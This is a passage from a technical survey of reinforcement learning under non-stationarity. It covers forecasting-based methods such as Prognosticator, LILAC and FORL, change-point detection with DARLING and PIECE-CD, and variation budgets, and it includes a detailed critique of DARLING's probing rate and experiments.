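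The opponent in training chooses the next parameters after seeing the agent's state and action, so the change is slow but still active. Zouitine and colleagues also tested the agents under passive change. In some tests, the parameters followed fixed linear, logarithmic, exponential or cosine paths. In another, they moved at random by up to 0.1 per step, a hundred times the limit used in training, and the TC agents consistently did better than agents trained with standard methods. This result is better evidence for passive problems than the scores against an opponent.

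For agents that can't observe ψ, Zouitine and colleagues fall back on a bound of the same form as the one by Chandak and colleagues. With rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case value drifts by at most γL_P/(1−γ)² + L_r/(1−γ) per step, where L_P is the limit on L1 drift. Like theirs, this bound is weak when γ is close to 1. It also requires a separate assumption that small changes in ψ cause only small changes in the transitions and rewards. That assumption can fail if, for example, a slightly heavier robot can no longer stand up.

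Later research has studied settings both with and without an opponent. *TCRL* (2026) keeps the opponent and trains agents that must also respect safety limits. The opponent's disturbances to the state are linked from one step to the next, but the trained agents remained safe even when disturbances at different steps were unrelated. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) instead uses a hidden parameter that drifts continuously at random and alters the transitions. The agent has to keep adapting without losing what it learned earlier.

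## Predicting the next task instead of reacting to it

A Lipschitz bound limits how far the task can move, but not in which direction. If a company on the eighth floor hires a few people every month, an elevator controller can expect more calls from that floor instead of preparing for every change the bound allows.

Passive change suits forecasting because the agent can treat the tasks as a time series, like daily temperatures, and acting on a forecast can't make the forecast wrong. In contrast, a navigation app can make its own forecast wrong if it predicts that a road will be empty and sends thousands of drivers there.

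An agent that only reacts to change lags behind it. Suppose the task drifts steadily and the agent fits its policy to the last nine episodes, weighting them equally. The policy then suits the task as it was in the middle episode, five episodes before the upcoming one. Using fewer episodes shortens the lag, but even an agent that learns the last episode's task perfectly is one episode behind.

Forecasting is simplest when the agent can measure what is changing. *SIA* (2026), a paper on controlling communication networks, describes agents that receive forecasts of external quantities as part of their state. For example, a video player that expects the bandwidth to drop can fill its buffer beforehand. Forecasting is harder when the agent sees only its own states, actions and rewards. It can then forecast either how well each policy will perform or a hidden variable that describes the task.

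### Forecasting how well a policy will perform

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, avoid modelling the task at all. Their algorithm, Prognosticator, assumes that the task changes only between episodes and that every policy's performance changes smoothly. It works as follows:

1. For each past episode i, it estimates what a candidate policy π would have earned. Another policy, β_i, was in use at the time, so the algorithm reweights the recorded rewards by importance sampling: Ĵ_i(π) = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ · Π_{l≤t} π(a_l|s_l)/β_i(a_l|s_l).
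2. It fits a curve to these estimates by least squares. The curve can be a straight line or a sum of sine and cosine waves.
3. It extends the curve to the next episode, or to several if the agent will keep the same policy for a while.
4. It adjusts the parameters of π to raise the forecast, and repeats.

Step 1 relies on passivity. Otherwise the estimates would need the second correction from *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*.

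Suppose an elevator can park in the lobby or on the eighth floor, where the company is growing. The estimated rewards for five past episodes are:

| Parking place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Forecast for episode 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Eighth floor | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 |

The lobby was better in every past episode, but the eighth floor has the better forecast. For a straight line fitted to five episodes, the forecast is a weighted sum of the past estimates, with weights −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 from oldest to newest. Because the earliest weights are negative, bad results long ago raise a policy's forecast by making its rise steeper. A method that only averages past results, even one that gives recent episodes more weight, would choose the lobby. When Prognosticator fits a straight line to 99 episodes, the first 33 have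 negative weights.

Extrapolation also magnifies errors. If the five estimates have independent errors with variance σ², their average has a variance of 0.2σ², but the straight-line forecast has a variance of 1.1σ². In the example, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 would make the agent choose the wrong parking place about a quarter of the time. More episodes reduce both variances, but the forecast's variance stays about four times that of the average.

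Importance sampling can make the errors far larger. Suppose β chooses between two actions with equal probability, while π chooses one of them with probability 0.9. Each step multiplies the importance weight by either 1.8 or 0.2. The weight still averages 1, but its mean square is 1.64ⁿ after n steps, which is about 140 after 10 steps and 55 billion after 50. Nearly every episode has a weight close to zero, and a rare one with a huge weight dominates the estimate. This would rule out the method for an elevator that makes 3,600 decisions per episode, unless π stayed very close to β.

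A second version of Prognosticator weights each episode in the regression by its importance ratio. An episode that π would almost never have produced then has almost no effect on the trend, instead of entering it as a reward of nearly zero. The weighting reduces variance but introduces some bias. Both versions also reward the policy for staying random, because a policy that never tries some actions leaves no data for evaluating policies that would. Chandak and colleagues found the results sensitive to the size of this reward. The policy adapts slowly if the reward is too large and overfits the forecast if it is too small.

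They tested both versions of Prognosticator on three simulated problems: recommending products to a user with seasonal tastes, reaching a moving goal, and dosing insulin for a patient whose sensitivity to it oscillates. One baseline kept adjusting its policy to the latest episode, and another fitted all past episodes equally. Both baselines deteriorated quickly as the tasks changed faster, while the weighted version of Prognosticator performed well on all three problems. On the insulin problem, where the importance weights varied most, the unweighted version did about as well as the baseline that fitted all episodes equally. When nothing changed, that baseline did best on the other two problems. The comparison used the best of 2,000 hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and problem, so it shows how the algorithms perform when well tuned.

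### Testing a forecast before using it

An agent that relies on a noisy forecast can replace a good policy with a worse one. Chandak and colleagues add a safety test in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*. Their algorithm, SPIN, uses part of the data to find a candidate policy and the rest to test it. It calculates confidence intervals for the future performance of both the candidate and the current policy, and switches only if the candidate's lower limit is above the current policy's upper limit.

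SPIN estimates the intervals with the wild bootstrap. This method takes the gaps between the fitted curve and the past estimates, flips the sign of each gap at random, adds the gaps back to the curve and fits a new curve. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecast might have varied. Chandak and colleagues prove that the intervals become accurate as the number of episodes grows, if the trend has the assumed form and the noise is independent from one episode to the next.

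The table shows the results on the recommendation problem, averaged over 1,000 hyperparameter settings. Each cell gives the improvement over the original policy, followed by how often the algorithm violated the safety requirement by using a worse policy. The target violation rate was at most 5%.

| Speed of change | SPIN | Forecast without a test | Test that assumes no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 (0.0%) | 0.73 (9.4%) | 0.85 (0.0%) |
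| 1 | 0.28 (4.7%) | 0.22 (37.6%) | 0.12 (19.8%) |
| 2 | 0.21 (6.4%) | 0.16 (40.2%) | 0.07 (15.3%) |
| 3 | 0.18 (6.6%) | 0.19 (38.6%) | 0.07 (11.9%) |

The test prevented most of the bad updates with little loss of reward, although SPIN slightly missed its target at the higher speeds of change. Assuming no change was most dangerous on the problems that changed most slowly. Faster change made the estimates more variable, so candidate policies rarely passed the test and the algorithm kept the original policy.

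SPIN and Prognosticator both assume smooth trends, so neither is reliable after a sudden jump. But some jumps recur, such as the drop in office traffic every Saturday. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, use past Saturdays to predict how a policy will perform on a future one. Saturdays make up a seventh of the data, so each counts seven times as much. A model of the rewards corrects for other differences between the dates. The estimate is biased if Saturdays are changing in ways the model misses, and the method needs some past data from the same kind of day.

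This method predicted future performance better than Prognosticator in experiments on synthetic and real recommendation data. It is designed for problems in which each decision has no effect on later ones, so it avoids the long products of probabilities that make importance sampling noisy over an episode.

### Inferring a hidden task variable

Prognosticator must keep updating its policy as the task changes. An agent could instead learn one policy that covers many tasks and predict which task comes next. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020) model the changing task as a dynamic-parameter MDP. A hidden variable z, such as the position of a target or the strength of the wind, determines the transitions and rewards. It stays fixed during each episode, and its value for the next episode is drawn from p(z′|z). A hidden-mode MDP has finitely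 many modes, but z can take continuous values.

Their algorithm, LILAC, trains several neural networks together:

- An encoder takes the record of a finished episode τ and estimates its z, as a distribution q(z|τ).
- A decoder predicts the next state and reward from the current state, the action and z.
- A network with memory, called an LSTM, predicts the next z from earlier ones.
- A policy network and a value network receive z as an extra input.

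The first three networks learn by maximizing, over all past episodes i,

Σᵢ { Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ; zᵢ) − KL( q(zᵢ|τᵢ) ‖ p(zᵢ|zᵢ₋₁) ) },

averaged over values of z drawn from the encoder. The first term is large when z contains what the decoder needs to reproduce the episode. The second term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalizes values of z that the LSTM could not have predicted. Old episodes remain useful for training the policy because each comes with its own z. When a new episode starts, the LSTM predicts z and the policy uses that prediction until the episode ends.

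In one experiment, a robot arm had to reach an invisible target that moved 0.5 radians around a circle after each episode. Always aiming for the centre would miss by the full radius, and aiming exactly at the last target would miss by about half the radius, but an agent that predicted the next target could hit it. With steps of 0.8 radians, aiming for the last target would miss by 78% of the radius, and with steps above 1.05 radians it would miss by more than aiming for the centre. LILAC's reward was nearly the same for steps of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 radians.

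Xie and colleagues also tested a running robot with a changing target speed and wind, a four-legged robot with a changing load, and an agent collecting food pellets in a changing wind. They used three random seeds per method. LILAC earned higher and more consistent rewards than soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm it builds on. SAC learned a compromise between tasks. LILAC also beat SLAC, which infers hidden information but does not model how one episode's task leads to the next. When the arm's target stayed still, LILAC did as well as SAC.

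However, every sequence of tasks was a noiseless sine wave or circle. The experiments show that LILAC can learn a regular cycle, but not that it can forecast less regular changes. The title of the version published in 2021, *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Continual Structured Non-Stationarity*, describes this setting more accurately.

For some of the cycles, p(z′|z) was also not enough to predict the next task. The running robot's target speed in episode i was 1.5 + 1.5 sin(0.5i), which passes through most speeds once on the way up and once on the way down. The current speed therefore doesn't determine the next one, and LILAC has to rely on the LSTM's memory of earlier episodes.

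*Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also forecasts the parameter that changes, but assumes the agent can observe it with some noise after each episode. The agent builds a model of the next task from the forecast and trains its policy in that model before the next episode.

### A separate variable for each change

LILAC uses a single vector z to describe everything that changes. If an elevator's traffic varies with the season while its motor wears out, the two changes are unrelated, but the agent has to learn them in combination. *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses separate variables for changes in the transitions and changes in the rewards, and splits each kind into individual factors. Its algorithm, FANS-RL, also learns a graph of which factors and actions affect which parts of the state. The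 policy then ignores any factor or part of the state that has no path to the reward.

They prove that if the agent could observe the factors, ideal data would determine the whole graph. When the factors are hidden, the data still determine how states, actions and rewards affect each other, which parts of the state the factors alter, and whether the reward function changes. They don't determine how the factors influence one another over time, so a forecast of the factors depends on whatever representation the network learns. The proof assumes there are no other hidden causes and does not cover agents that learn from images.

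On a task in which a robot arm inserts a peg into a moving target, FANS-RL had a best average return of 18.01. ZeUS, which uses one shared variable, reached 12.45, and three other methods scored between 3.9 and 6.4. It isn't clear how much prediction contributed, because Feng and colleagues describe the target's position both as periodic and as a random draw from a small interval. A random position would leave little to forecast. In tests on the running robot, removing the separate variables hurt performance most, followed by no longer training the model to predict the next state. FANS-RL's advantage over other methods grew when the task changed faster. Learning the graph takes a lot of computation, which limits the size of problems the method can handle.

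### Forecasting less regular changes

More recent work has tested forecasts on less regular sequences. WISDOM, the algorithm in *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, infers a task variable at every step and separates its slow trend from its fast variation. The simplest form of this separation replaces neighbouring values with their average and difference, then repeats this on the averages. The policy uses a filtered version of the sequence, which the network also learns to predict. In the experiments, tasks changed mid-episode, after random periods of about 60 steps.

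The table shows average success rates over eight robot-arm tasks, calculated from the paper's results for each task:

| Method | How it handles changing tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| WISDOM | Wavelets | 97% |
| COREP | Causal graph | 84% |
| SeCBAD | Detects changes from rewards | 69% |
| SAC | Ignores them | 66% |
| PEARL | Infers the task but not how it changes | 66% |
| TRIO | Forecasts with a Gaussian process | 12% |
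| CEMRL | Sorts tasks into clusters | 7% |

SAC beat both TRIO and CEMRL on seven of the eight tasks, so modeling the changes poorly was usually worse than not modeling them at all. On simpler problems where only a few parameters varied, TRIO learned faster than PEARL. The experiments didn't include LILAC or FANS-RL, so they don't show whether WISDOM would beat either one.

*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) uses real time series instead of artificial cycles. In its problems the rewards and transitions stay fixed, but in each episode an unknown offset shifts what the agent observes. A robot in a maze, for example, might seem to be two metres north of where it is throughout an episode. The paper's method, FORL, forecasts the offsets with Lag-Llama, a general forecasting model that needs no training on the series.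 It then corrects the forecast during the episode. If the robot moves north three steps and hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall, whatever its sensors show. A second model, trained on data without offsets, generates positions that fit the robot's recent movements, and FORL chooses the forecast that puts the robot closest to one of them.

Across eight navigation and manipulation problems, each with five series, an agent that ignored the offsets scored 10 on average, one that used only the forecasts scored 23, and FORL scored 48. Correcting the forecasts therefore added more to the score than the forecasts alone did. LILAC can't make such corrections because it keeps the same z for the whole episode, though Xie and colleagues suggest updating it during the episode as a natural extension.

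Several papers from 2026 use forecasts to keep agents safe. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) compares how fast conditions are likely to change with how fast the agent can adapt. The required speed of adaptation is the forecast change over the next H steps divided by H. The agent's capacity is based on the largest recent change it handled without an emergency fallback. If the required speed exceeds this capacity, the agent restricts its actions in advance. In a simulated highway merge, this led to fewer safety violations than fixed constraints, but the agent read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator instead of inferring them. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same comparison, and *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints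 for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets constraints from forecasts several steps ahead.

### When a forecast is worse than none

A forecast can do harm when the agent has seen too few tasks. The target speeds in LILAC's running experiment, starting from i = 0, are 1.50, 2.22, 2.76 and 3.00. A straight line fitted to these four points predicts 3.63 for the next episode, but the true value is 2.86. Repeating the last speed would be much closer. A sine wave would fit better, but the agent has little reason to choose one before it has seen the speed fall. Even then, it needs enough episodes to estimate the wave's period.

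If the changes follow no pattern, more data doesn't help predict the next task. In the coin game, a trend line can only fit the noise, and its forecast has about four times the variance of a plain average. An agent that acts on this forecast will keep switching actions for no benefit.

Forecasts can also fail on real series. In the experiments by Ada and colleagues, using the forecasts without correction was worse than ignoring the offsets in 6 of the 40 combinations of problem and series, all involving the same two series. In one maze, ignoring the offsets scored 22.7, using the uncorrected forecasts scored 1.3, and FORL, which corrected the same forecasts, scored 24.3.

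## Piecewise stationarity and the detection of changes

Some changes are too rare or irregular to forecast. If a company leaves the eighth floor after six years, an elevator controller has no series of earlier moves to extrapolate from. But if the traffic pattern stays the same for months between such events, the controller has time to learn it well. It then needs to detect each change and start learning again.

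A change-point is an episode at which the rewards or transition probabilities change. If there are N_T change-points in T episodes, they divide the run into N_T + 1 segments, and the task is fixed within each one. Piecewise stationarity limits only how often the task changes. It doesn't limit the size of a change or require tasks to recur. Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, allows change-points at any step and notes the two extremes, in which the task changes at every step or never changes. The assumption helps only if N_T is much smaller than T, which is not the case in the coin game, where about half of all rounds are change-points.

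Suppose somebody told the agent whenever the task changed. The best algorithms for a fixed task have a regret of order √(SAH³n) over n episodes, up to logarithmic factors. An agent that restarted such an algorithm at every change-point would have, with segments of equal length, a total regret of about

(N_T + 1) · √(SAH³ · T/(N_T + 1)) = √(SAH³ (N_T + 1) T).

This grows more slowly than T as long as N_T does. In practice the agent isn't told when changes occur, so it must either restart on a schedule or detect them.

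### Early methods

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) handle N changes in a run of T steps by restarting their algorithm, UCRL2, on a schedule of gradually lengthening intervals. UCRL2 learns a model of the task and plans with the most favourable version that fits the data. A rough calculation with a fixed interval W gives the right order of regret. Each change can spoil up to W steps, so N changes lose about NW. Relearning after each of the T/W restarts loses about √W, or T/√W in total. These losses are equal when W is about (T/N)^(2/3), which gives a regret of order N^(1/3) T^(2/3). With 8 changes in 50,000 steps, that is about 2,700 before constants, compared with about 630 for √(NT). The schedule also requires knowing N, and its restarts discard useful knowledge when the task has not changed.

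Da Silva and colleagues (2006) instead kept a library of models, which they called context detection. The agent scores each model by how well it predicts recent experience and uses the best one. When all of them predict badly, it adds a new model. This suits tasks that recur, like the morning rush, and doesn't require knowing the number of tasks in advance. Padakandla and two co-authors later combined Q-learning with a test for change-points, keeping a separate table of action values for each task. Both methods rely on the agent's ordinary experience to detect changes, and that experience may not contain the necessary evidence.

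### Why a good policy misses changes

An agent with a good policy avoids poor actions, so it rarely detects when one of them has become good. As in the earlier example with actions A and B, the agent has to keep trying actions that look worse. If it tries them more often, it detects changes sooner but loses more reward.

Noise makes changes harder to detect. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* that standard bandit algorithms choose a poor arm only about log T times in T rounds. A good change detector also needs about log T samples, so collecting them from ordinary play could take all T rounds.

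Their solution is to force the agent to explore. Suppose it spends a fraction α of its rounds trying all A arms in turn. Exploring costs about αT. Each arm gets a sample every A/α rounds, so detecting N_T changes takes about N_T (A/α) log T rounds in total. The two losses balance at

α ≈ √( A N_T log T / T ),

for a regret of order √(A N_T T log T). With 4 arms, 8 changes and 50,000 rounds, α is about one round in 12.

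This formula requires N_T. Huang and colleagues avoid that by replacing N_T with k, the number of restarts so far plus one, so the agent explores more as it detects more changes. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* by Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) instead has the agent explore less the longer it goes without an alarm. In a restless bandit, every arm has a state that keeps changing whether or not the agent chooses that arm. The j-th round of exploration after an alarm starts at a time roughly proportional to j², so the gaps between rounds keep growing. A segment of n time steps then contains about 2α√n exploratory choices, where α now sets the amount of exploration. Over M segments of length T/M, these add up to about 2α√(MT). The detection delays also add up to a multiple of √(MT), so the same α works for any M.

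An agent that explores less late in a segment is slower to detect the change that ends it. But when segments are long, there are few changes, so the agent can tolerate a longer delay in detecting each one. Li and colleagues measure only the excess regret over an oracle that restarts the same base algorithm at the true change-points. They prove that this excess is of order √(LMAT) up to logarithmic factors, where L measures how slowly the arms' states mix. Slow mixing matters because an arm that stays in a bad state for a long time can look as if it has changed.

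### How DARLING works

DARLING, the method of Gerogiannis and colleagues, applies forced exploration and restarts to full MDPs. It can be wrapped around any algorithm for a fixed task, which serves as the base learner. For problems small enough to list every state, they use UCB-MQ, a version of Q-learning that gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. DARLING works as follows:

1. The first episode after each restart is a probing episode, and so is every ⌈1/α_k⌉-th episode after it. The base learner controls all other episodes.
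2. In a probing episode, the agent chooses every action uniformly at random.
3. Whenever it takes action a in state s at step h, it adds the reward to a stream of data for (s,a,h). It also keeps a transition stream for each possible next state s′, and adds a 1 if it moved to s′ and a 0 if it didn't.
4. It tests each updated stream for a change in its average.
5. If any test raises an alarm, it resets the base learner and empties every stream at the end of the episode.

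With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 400 reward streams and 4,000 transition streams. One probing episode adds a value to 10 reward streams and 100 transition streams. The base learner never receives the probing data, so its usual regret bound still holds between restarts.

DARLING restarts after any change it detects, even one that does not change the best policy. Huang and colleagues defend the same choice for bandits, arguing that finding out whether the best arm has changed is about as hard as learning again from scratch.

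The test is a generalized likelihood-ratio test. It asks whether two averages, one before some point and one after, explain a stream much better than a single average. For a stream of n values between 0 and 1, it considers every split into a first part of t values and a second part of n − t, and computes

G_t = t · kl(μ₁, μ) + (n − t) · kl(μ₂, μ),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two parts and μ is the average of the whole stream. The function kl(x,y) = x ln(x/y) + (1−x) ln((1−x)/(1−y)) measures how badly a probability y fits data with average x. In the experiments, the test raises an alarm if any G_t reaches ln(n^(3/2)/δ), with δ = 1/√T. Because the test tries every split, it needs neither the time of the change nor its size.

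The clearest possible change is a stream of zeros followed by an equal number of ones. For a stream of n values, G_t at the right split is n ln 2. With T = 50,000, this first reaches the threshold at n = 14, so no stream with fewer than 14 values can trigger an alarm. Smaller changes take far longer to detect. If half the values come from before the change and the average on each side equals its expected value, a jump from 0.25 to 0.75 takes about 94 values to detect, and one from 0.475 to 0.525 takes about 16,000.

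### What the guarantee requires

The regret bound for DARLING has two main assumptions. The first is that random actions reach every state at every step h with probability at least some p_m > 0. Otherwise a change could happen in a state that probing never visits. This assumption only makes sense for states that can occur at step h, because each episode starts in one given state and the others have probability zero at the first step. Even then, p_m is at most 1/S if all S states can occur at some step, so random probing is hopeless for the elevator, which has 3 × 10²² states.

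The second assumption is that change-points are far enough apart. Before the first change, the agent must have time to collect enough samples of the original task. Every later segment must be long enough for the agent to detect the previous change and then collect samples of the new task. Huang and colleagues need a similar condition in their proof for bandits because, if the agent misses a change, its data mixes two tasks when the next change arrives, which may make the next change harder to detect. Their condition allows at most about √(T/log T) changes in T rounds, or 68 in 50,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. They expect detectors to catch up after a miss in practice, and report that this happened in their simulations.

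Under these assumptions, Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that DARLING's dynamic regret is of order

√(SAH³ N_T T)

up to logarithmic factors, if it probes at the rate

α_k = √(kSAH) / (2√T (log T)²).

DARLING needs T to set this rate, but not N_T. The regret comes from the base learner, probing episodes, detection delays, and the small chance of a false or missed alarm. Each probing episode adds at most H to the regret. With about N_T restarts, the total from probing is HTα, which is of order √(SAH³ N_T T), the same order as the base learner's regret.

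The delays, however, can exceed the stated order, because the bound treats p_m as a constant. In the proof, the number of probes needed to detect a change grows with (A/p_m)². Since p_m is at most 1/S when every state can occur, the excess can be a factor of about SA/H. This looks repairable, because a sharper inequality for counting rare events would replace (A/p_m)² with A/p_m, and the stated order would then hold for p_m close to 1/S.

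Gerogiannis and colleagues also extend DARLING to linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features and the number of states can be infinite. The algorithm cannot probe infinitely many states, but probing d suitable state-action pairs is enough to detect a change in the underlying parameters. The regret bound becomes d√(H³ N_T T). This extension requires a stricter reachability assumption. At each step, random actions must produce each of the d pairs with probability at least 1/(2d), so together these pairs must account for at least half of all visits.

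### The lower bound

Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the order √(SAH³ N_T T) for all piecewise stationary problems. They start from a problem that is hard to learn even when it never changes. The agent begins in a waiting state, decides when to leave, and then walks down a tree of choices to one of its leaves. An action at the leaf sends the agent to a good state, which later gives a reward of 1 per step, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. Every combination of leaf, action and arrival time leads to the good state with probability ½, except for one, unknown to the agent, that does so with probability ½ + ε.

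There are about SAH combinations, ignoring constants, and the agent can try only one per episode. In n episodes it can try each about n/(SAH) times. Telling ½ + ε from ½ takes about 1/ε² tries, so the agent can't reliably find the secret if ε is about √(SAH/n). Each miss costs about εH, which adds up to

n · H · √(SAH/n) = √(SAH³n).

The proof for the piecewise stationary version divides the run into N_T + 1 equal segments and chooses anew between two cases in each. Either the original combination is still the best, or a better one has probability ½ + 2ε. This better combination is the one the algorithm would try least often. The algorithm can't distinguish the two cases well enough to do well in both, and earlier segments give no information about the current one. Averaging over all 2^(N_T+1) sequences of choices shows that at least one sequence causes a regret of the stated order.

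The change-points in this proof are evenly spaced, and the argument would still work if the agent knew them. The bound therefore includes the regret from relearning after each change but not the regret from detecting it. Huang and colleagues say the same of their own lower bounds for bandits, which they suspect may be too low for that reason. When DARLING's assumptions hold and p_m is not too small, not knowing when the task changes increases its regret by at most logarithmic factors.

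The upper and lower bounds apply to different problems, though. The proof of the lower bound uses changes too small to detect within a segment, while DARLING's guarantee requires the agent to detect every change in time. The same rate appears in both bounds, but the lower bound doesn't show that this rate is the best possible on the problems DARLING's guarantee covers.

### The experiments and the scale of the theory

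Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on five tabular and five linear problems, each for 50,000 episodes. In the combination lock, for example, the first action leads to one of two chains. A wrong action at any step drops the agent into a sink with a small reward, and the chains' final rewards of 1 and 0.25 swap at each change-point. Segment lengths were random, averaging about 76, 660 or 5,743 episodes, which gave about 659, 76 or 9 changes per run. Other tests used gradual drift. DARLING collected more reward than every competitor in every abrupt setting, including MASTER, an earlier prior-free method whose proof they found flawed. It also took only 0.83 milliseconds per episode on the tabular problems.

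These tests were far outside the range of the theorem. For a problem with S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and 659 changes, √(SAH³ N_T T) is about 1.1 million, but an agent can't lose more than 500,000 in total. The separation assumption is even further from being met. Even with p_m at its largest possible value of 0.1, it requires more than 22 million episodes before the first change. A run would have to last about four trillion episodes to fit even one change. Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all their experiments violate the assumptions, and they present the results as evidence that the method works even when the assumptions don't hold.

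The probing rate is a bigger problem, because it is part of the algorithm. For the same S, A and H, and with natural logarithms, the theorem's initial rate is one probe in about 2,600 episodes. A run without restarts would contain about 20 probes, including one in the first episode. A stream that each probe samples with probability p_m/A = 1/40 would need about 560 probes, or 1.5 million episodes, to collect the minimum of 14 values.

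The experimental section states that α_k follows the theorems. The appendix describes the benchmarks in detail and gives no other rate. Applying the formulas to each benchmark gives the following numbers, assuming no restarts:

| Benchmark | Size | Episodes between probes | Probes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | S=10, A=2, H=5 | 5,236 | 10 |
| DeepSea | S=11, A=2, H=5 | 4,992 | 11 |
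| Forked RiverSwim | S=11, A=3, H=12 | 2,631 | 20 |
| FourRoom | S=40, A=4, H=10 | 1,309 | 39 |
| NRoom | S=84, A=4, H=18 | 674 | 75 |
| Four linear problems | d=10 | 16,556 | 4 |
| Block low-rank (linear) | d=12 | 15,114 | 4 |

A probing episode adds at most one value to any stream, so on seven of the ten benchmarks no stream can reach 14 values and DARLING can never restart. With logarithms to base 10, the linear problems would still get only 17 or 18 probes per run, and at least 14 of those probes would have to sample the same stream for a restart to be possible.

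On the other three benchmarks, an alarm is possible but would hardly ever come from a real change, because only the rewards at distant goals change and random actions seldom reach those goals. In Forked RiverSwim, the two large rewards are also nearly equal, at 1 and 0.95. Detecting their swap would take almost 900 values from one stream if half of them came from before the swap, but the whole run has only 20 probes.

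Such probes would also be too rare to keep up with the changes. In the fastest-changing setting of the combination lock, the task would change about 69 times between consecutive probes. In the slowest, there would be about one probe per segment.

If the experiments used the stated rate, then on most benchmarks DARLING was its base learner with a few random episodes added, and its advantage must have come from something other than detection. The base learners, UCB-MQ and its linear counterpart LSVI-UCB++, are strong algorithms for fixed tasks and may have adapted to the changes well enough without restarting. Some competitors may also have lost reward by restarting too often or exploring too much. DARLING's good results under gradual drift, which has no sudden jumps to detect, fit this explanation.

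The other possibility is that the experiments probed more often than stated. Probes are rare mostly because of the divisor 2(log T)², which is about 234 for this T. Without it, the 10-state example would have a probe every 11 episodes, and the regret bound would have the same order up to logarithms. An implementation that omitted the divisor could well have detected changes, but its settings would differ from the paper's.

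Gerogiannis and colleagues give good evidence that the complete program performs well on these benchmarks, but they don't show that detecting changes is the reason. They don't report the reward of each base learner on its own or the number of alarms in each run, two simple measurements that would settle the question.

The detector in the experiments was more sensitive than the proof allows. The appendix gives a higher threshold for the general case, and with that threshold and δ = 1/T, the detector would need at least 100 values to trigger an alarm. The theorem requires δ to be even smaller than 1/T.

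### When ordinary operation reveals the change

Probing is necessary because a change can improve an action the agent no longer takes. But in some problems, every change that matters also affects what the agent observes in normal operation. Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026) study such a problem in *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation*. They use "passive" to mean that the controller detects changes without probing, whereas elsewhere in this field it describes changes that the agent doesn't influence.

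The task is to keep the output of a machine as close to zero as possible. In the simplest case, the output follows

yₜ₊₁ = a yₜ + b uₜ + wₜ₊₁,

where u is the control input and w is random noise. The ideal controller chooses uₜ = −(a/b) yₜ, which cancels everything predictable and leaves only the noise. If a = 0.5 and b = 1, this means uₜ = −0.5yₜ. Now suppose that a rises to 0.9. The old controller leaves yₜ₊₁ = 0.4yₜ + wₜ₊₁, and the variance of the output settles at 1/(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 1.19 times that of the noise. A controller that knows the noise level can see that something is wrong without trying anything new.

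The agent still can't detect some changes. If a becomes 0.8 and b becomes 1.6, the old controller still cancels the predictable part exactly, so it is still the best controller and missing the change does no harm. In a bandit, a missed change can leave the agent choosing a worse arm, because the reward of the chosen arm doesn't show how good the others have become.

The algorithm, PIECE-CD, uses random inputs for a while at the start and after each alarm to learn a and b. The rest of the time, it controls the machine normally and averages the squares of recent outputs, sampled at regular intervals. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds the noise variance by more than half the smallest excess it has to detect. Madhusudanarao and Singh prove that, with high probability, the regret is of order (C + 1) log T for C changes, where regret is the total squared output that the controller could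 have cancelled. In contrast, they cite a lower bound of order √T for bandits with as few as two changes.

The much better rate depends on knowing how the output behaves under perfect control. The controller must know the variance of the noise and a bound on the noise's size, and every change must raise the output's variance by at least a known amount Δ. The changes must also be far enough apart, and the system must meet conditions on stability and on the size of the inputs. An elevator controller has no comparable benchmark, so it can't tell from an average wait of 15 seconds whether that is the best possible in today's traffic or whether a different parking policy could now achieve 12.

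The constants are large here too. In the example, Δ is about 0.19 times the noise variance. If the noise is uniformly distributed, the run lasts 50,000 steps and the allowed chance of failure is 5%, the proof's formula requires averaging over more than three million outputs. The theorem shows that regret can grow logarithmically, but its settings would be unusable in a run of that length.

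## Variation budgets: limiting the total amount of change

Change detection works best when changes are few, large and far apart. If a company leaves the building over a weekend, the elevator controller can detect the change and start learning again, but if the company gives up its offices desk by desk over two years, there is no single moment to detect. A variation budget covers both cases because it limits only the total change over the run, not when or how suddenly it happens.

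Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, brought this idea to bandits. For problems with episodes, *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* defines one budget for rewards and one for transitions:

Δ_r = Σₜ Σ_h max over (s,a) of | r_{t+1,h}(s,a) − r_{t,h}(s,a) |

Δ_p = Σₜ Σ_h max over (s,a) of ‖ p_{t+1,h}(·|s,a) − p_{t,h}(·|s,a) ‖₁

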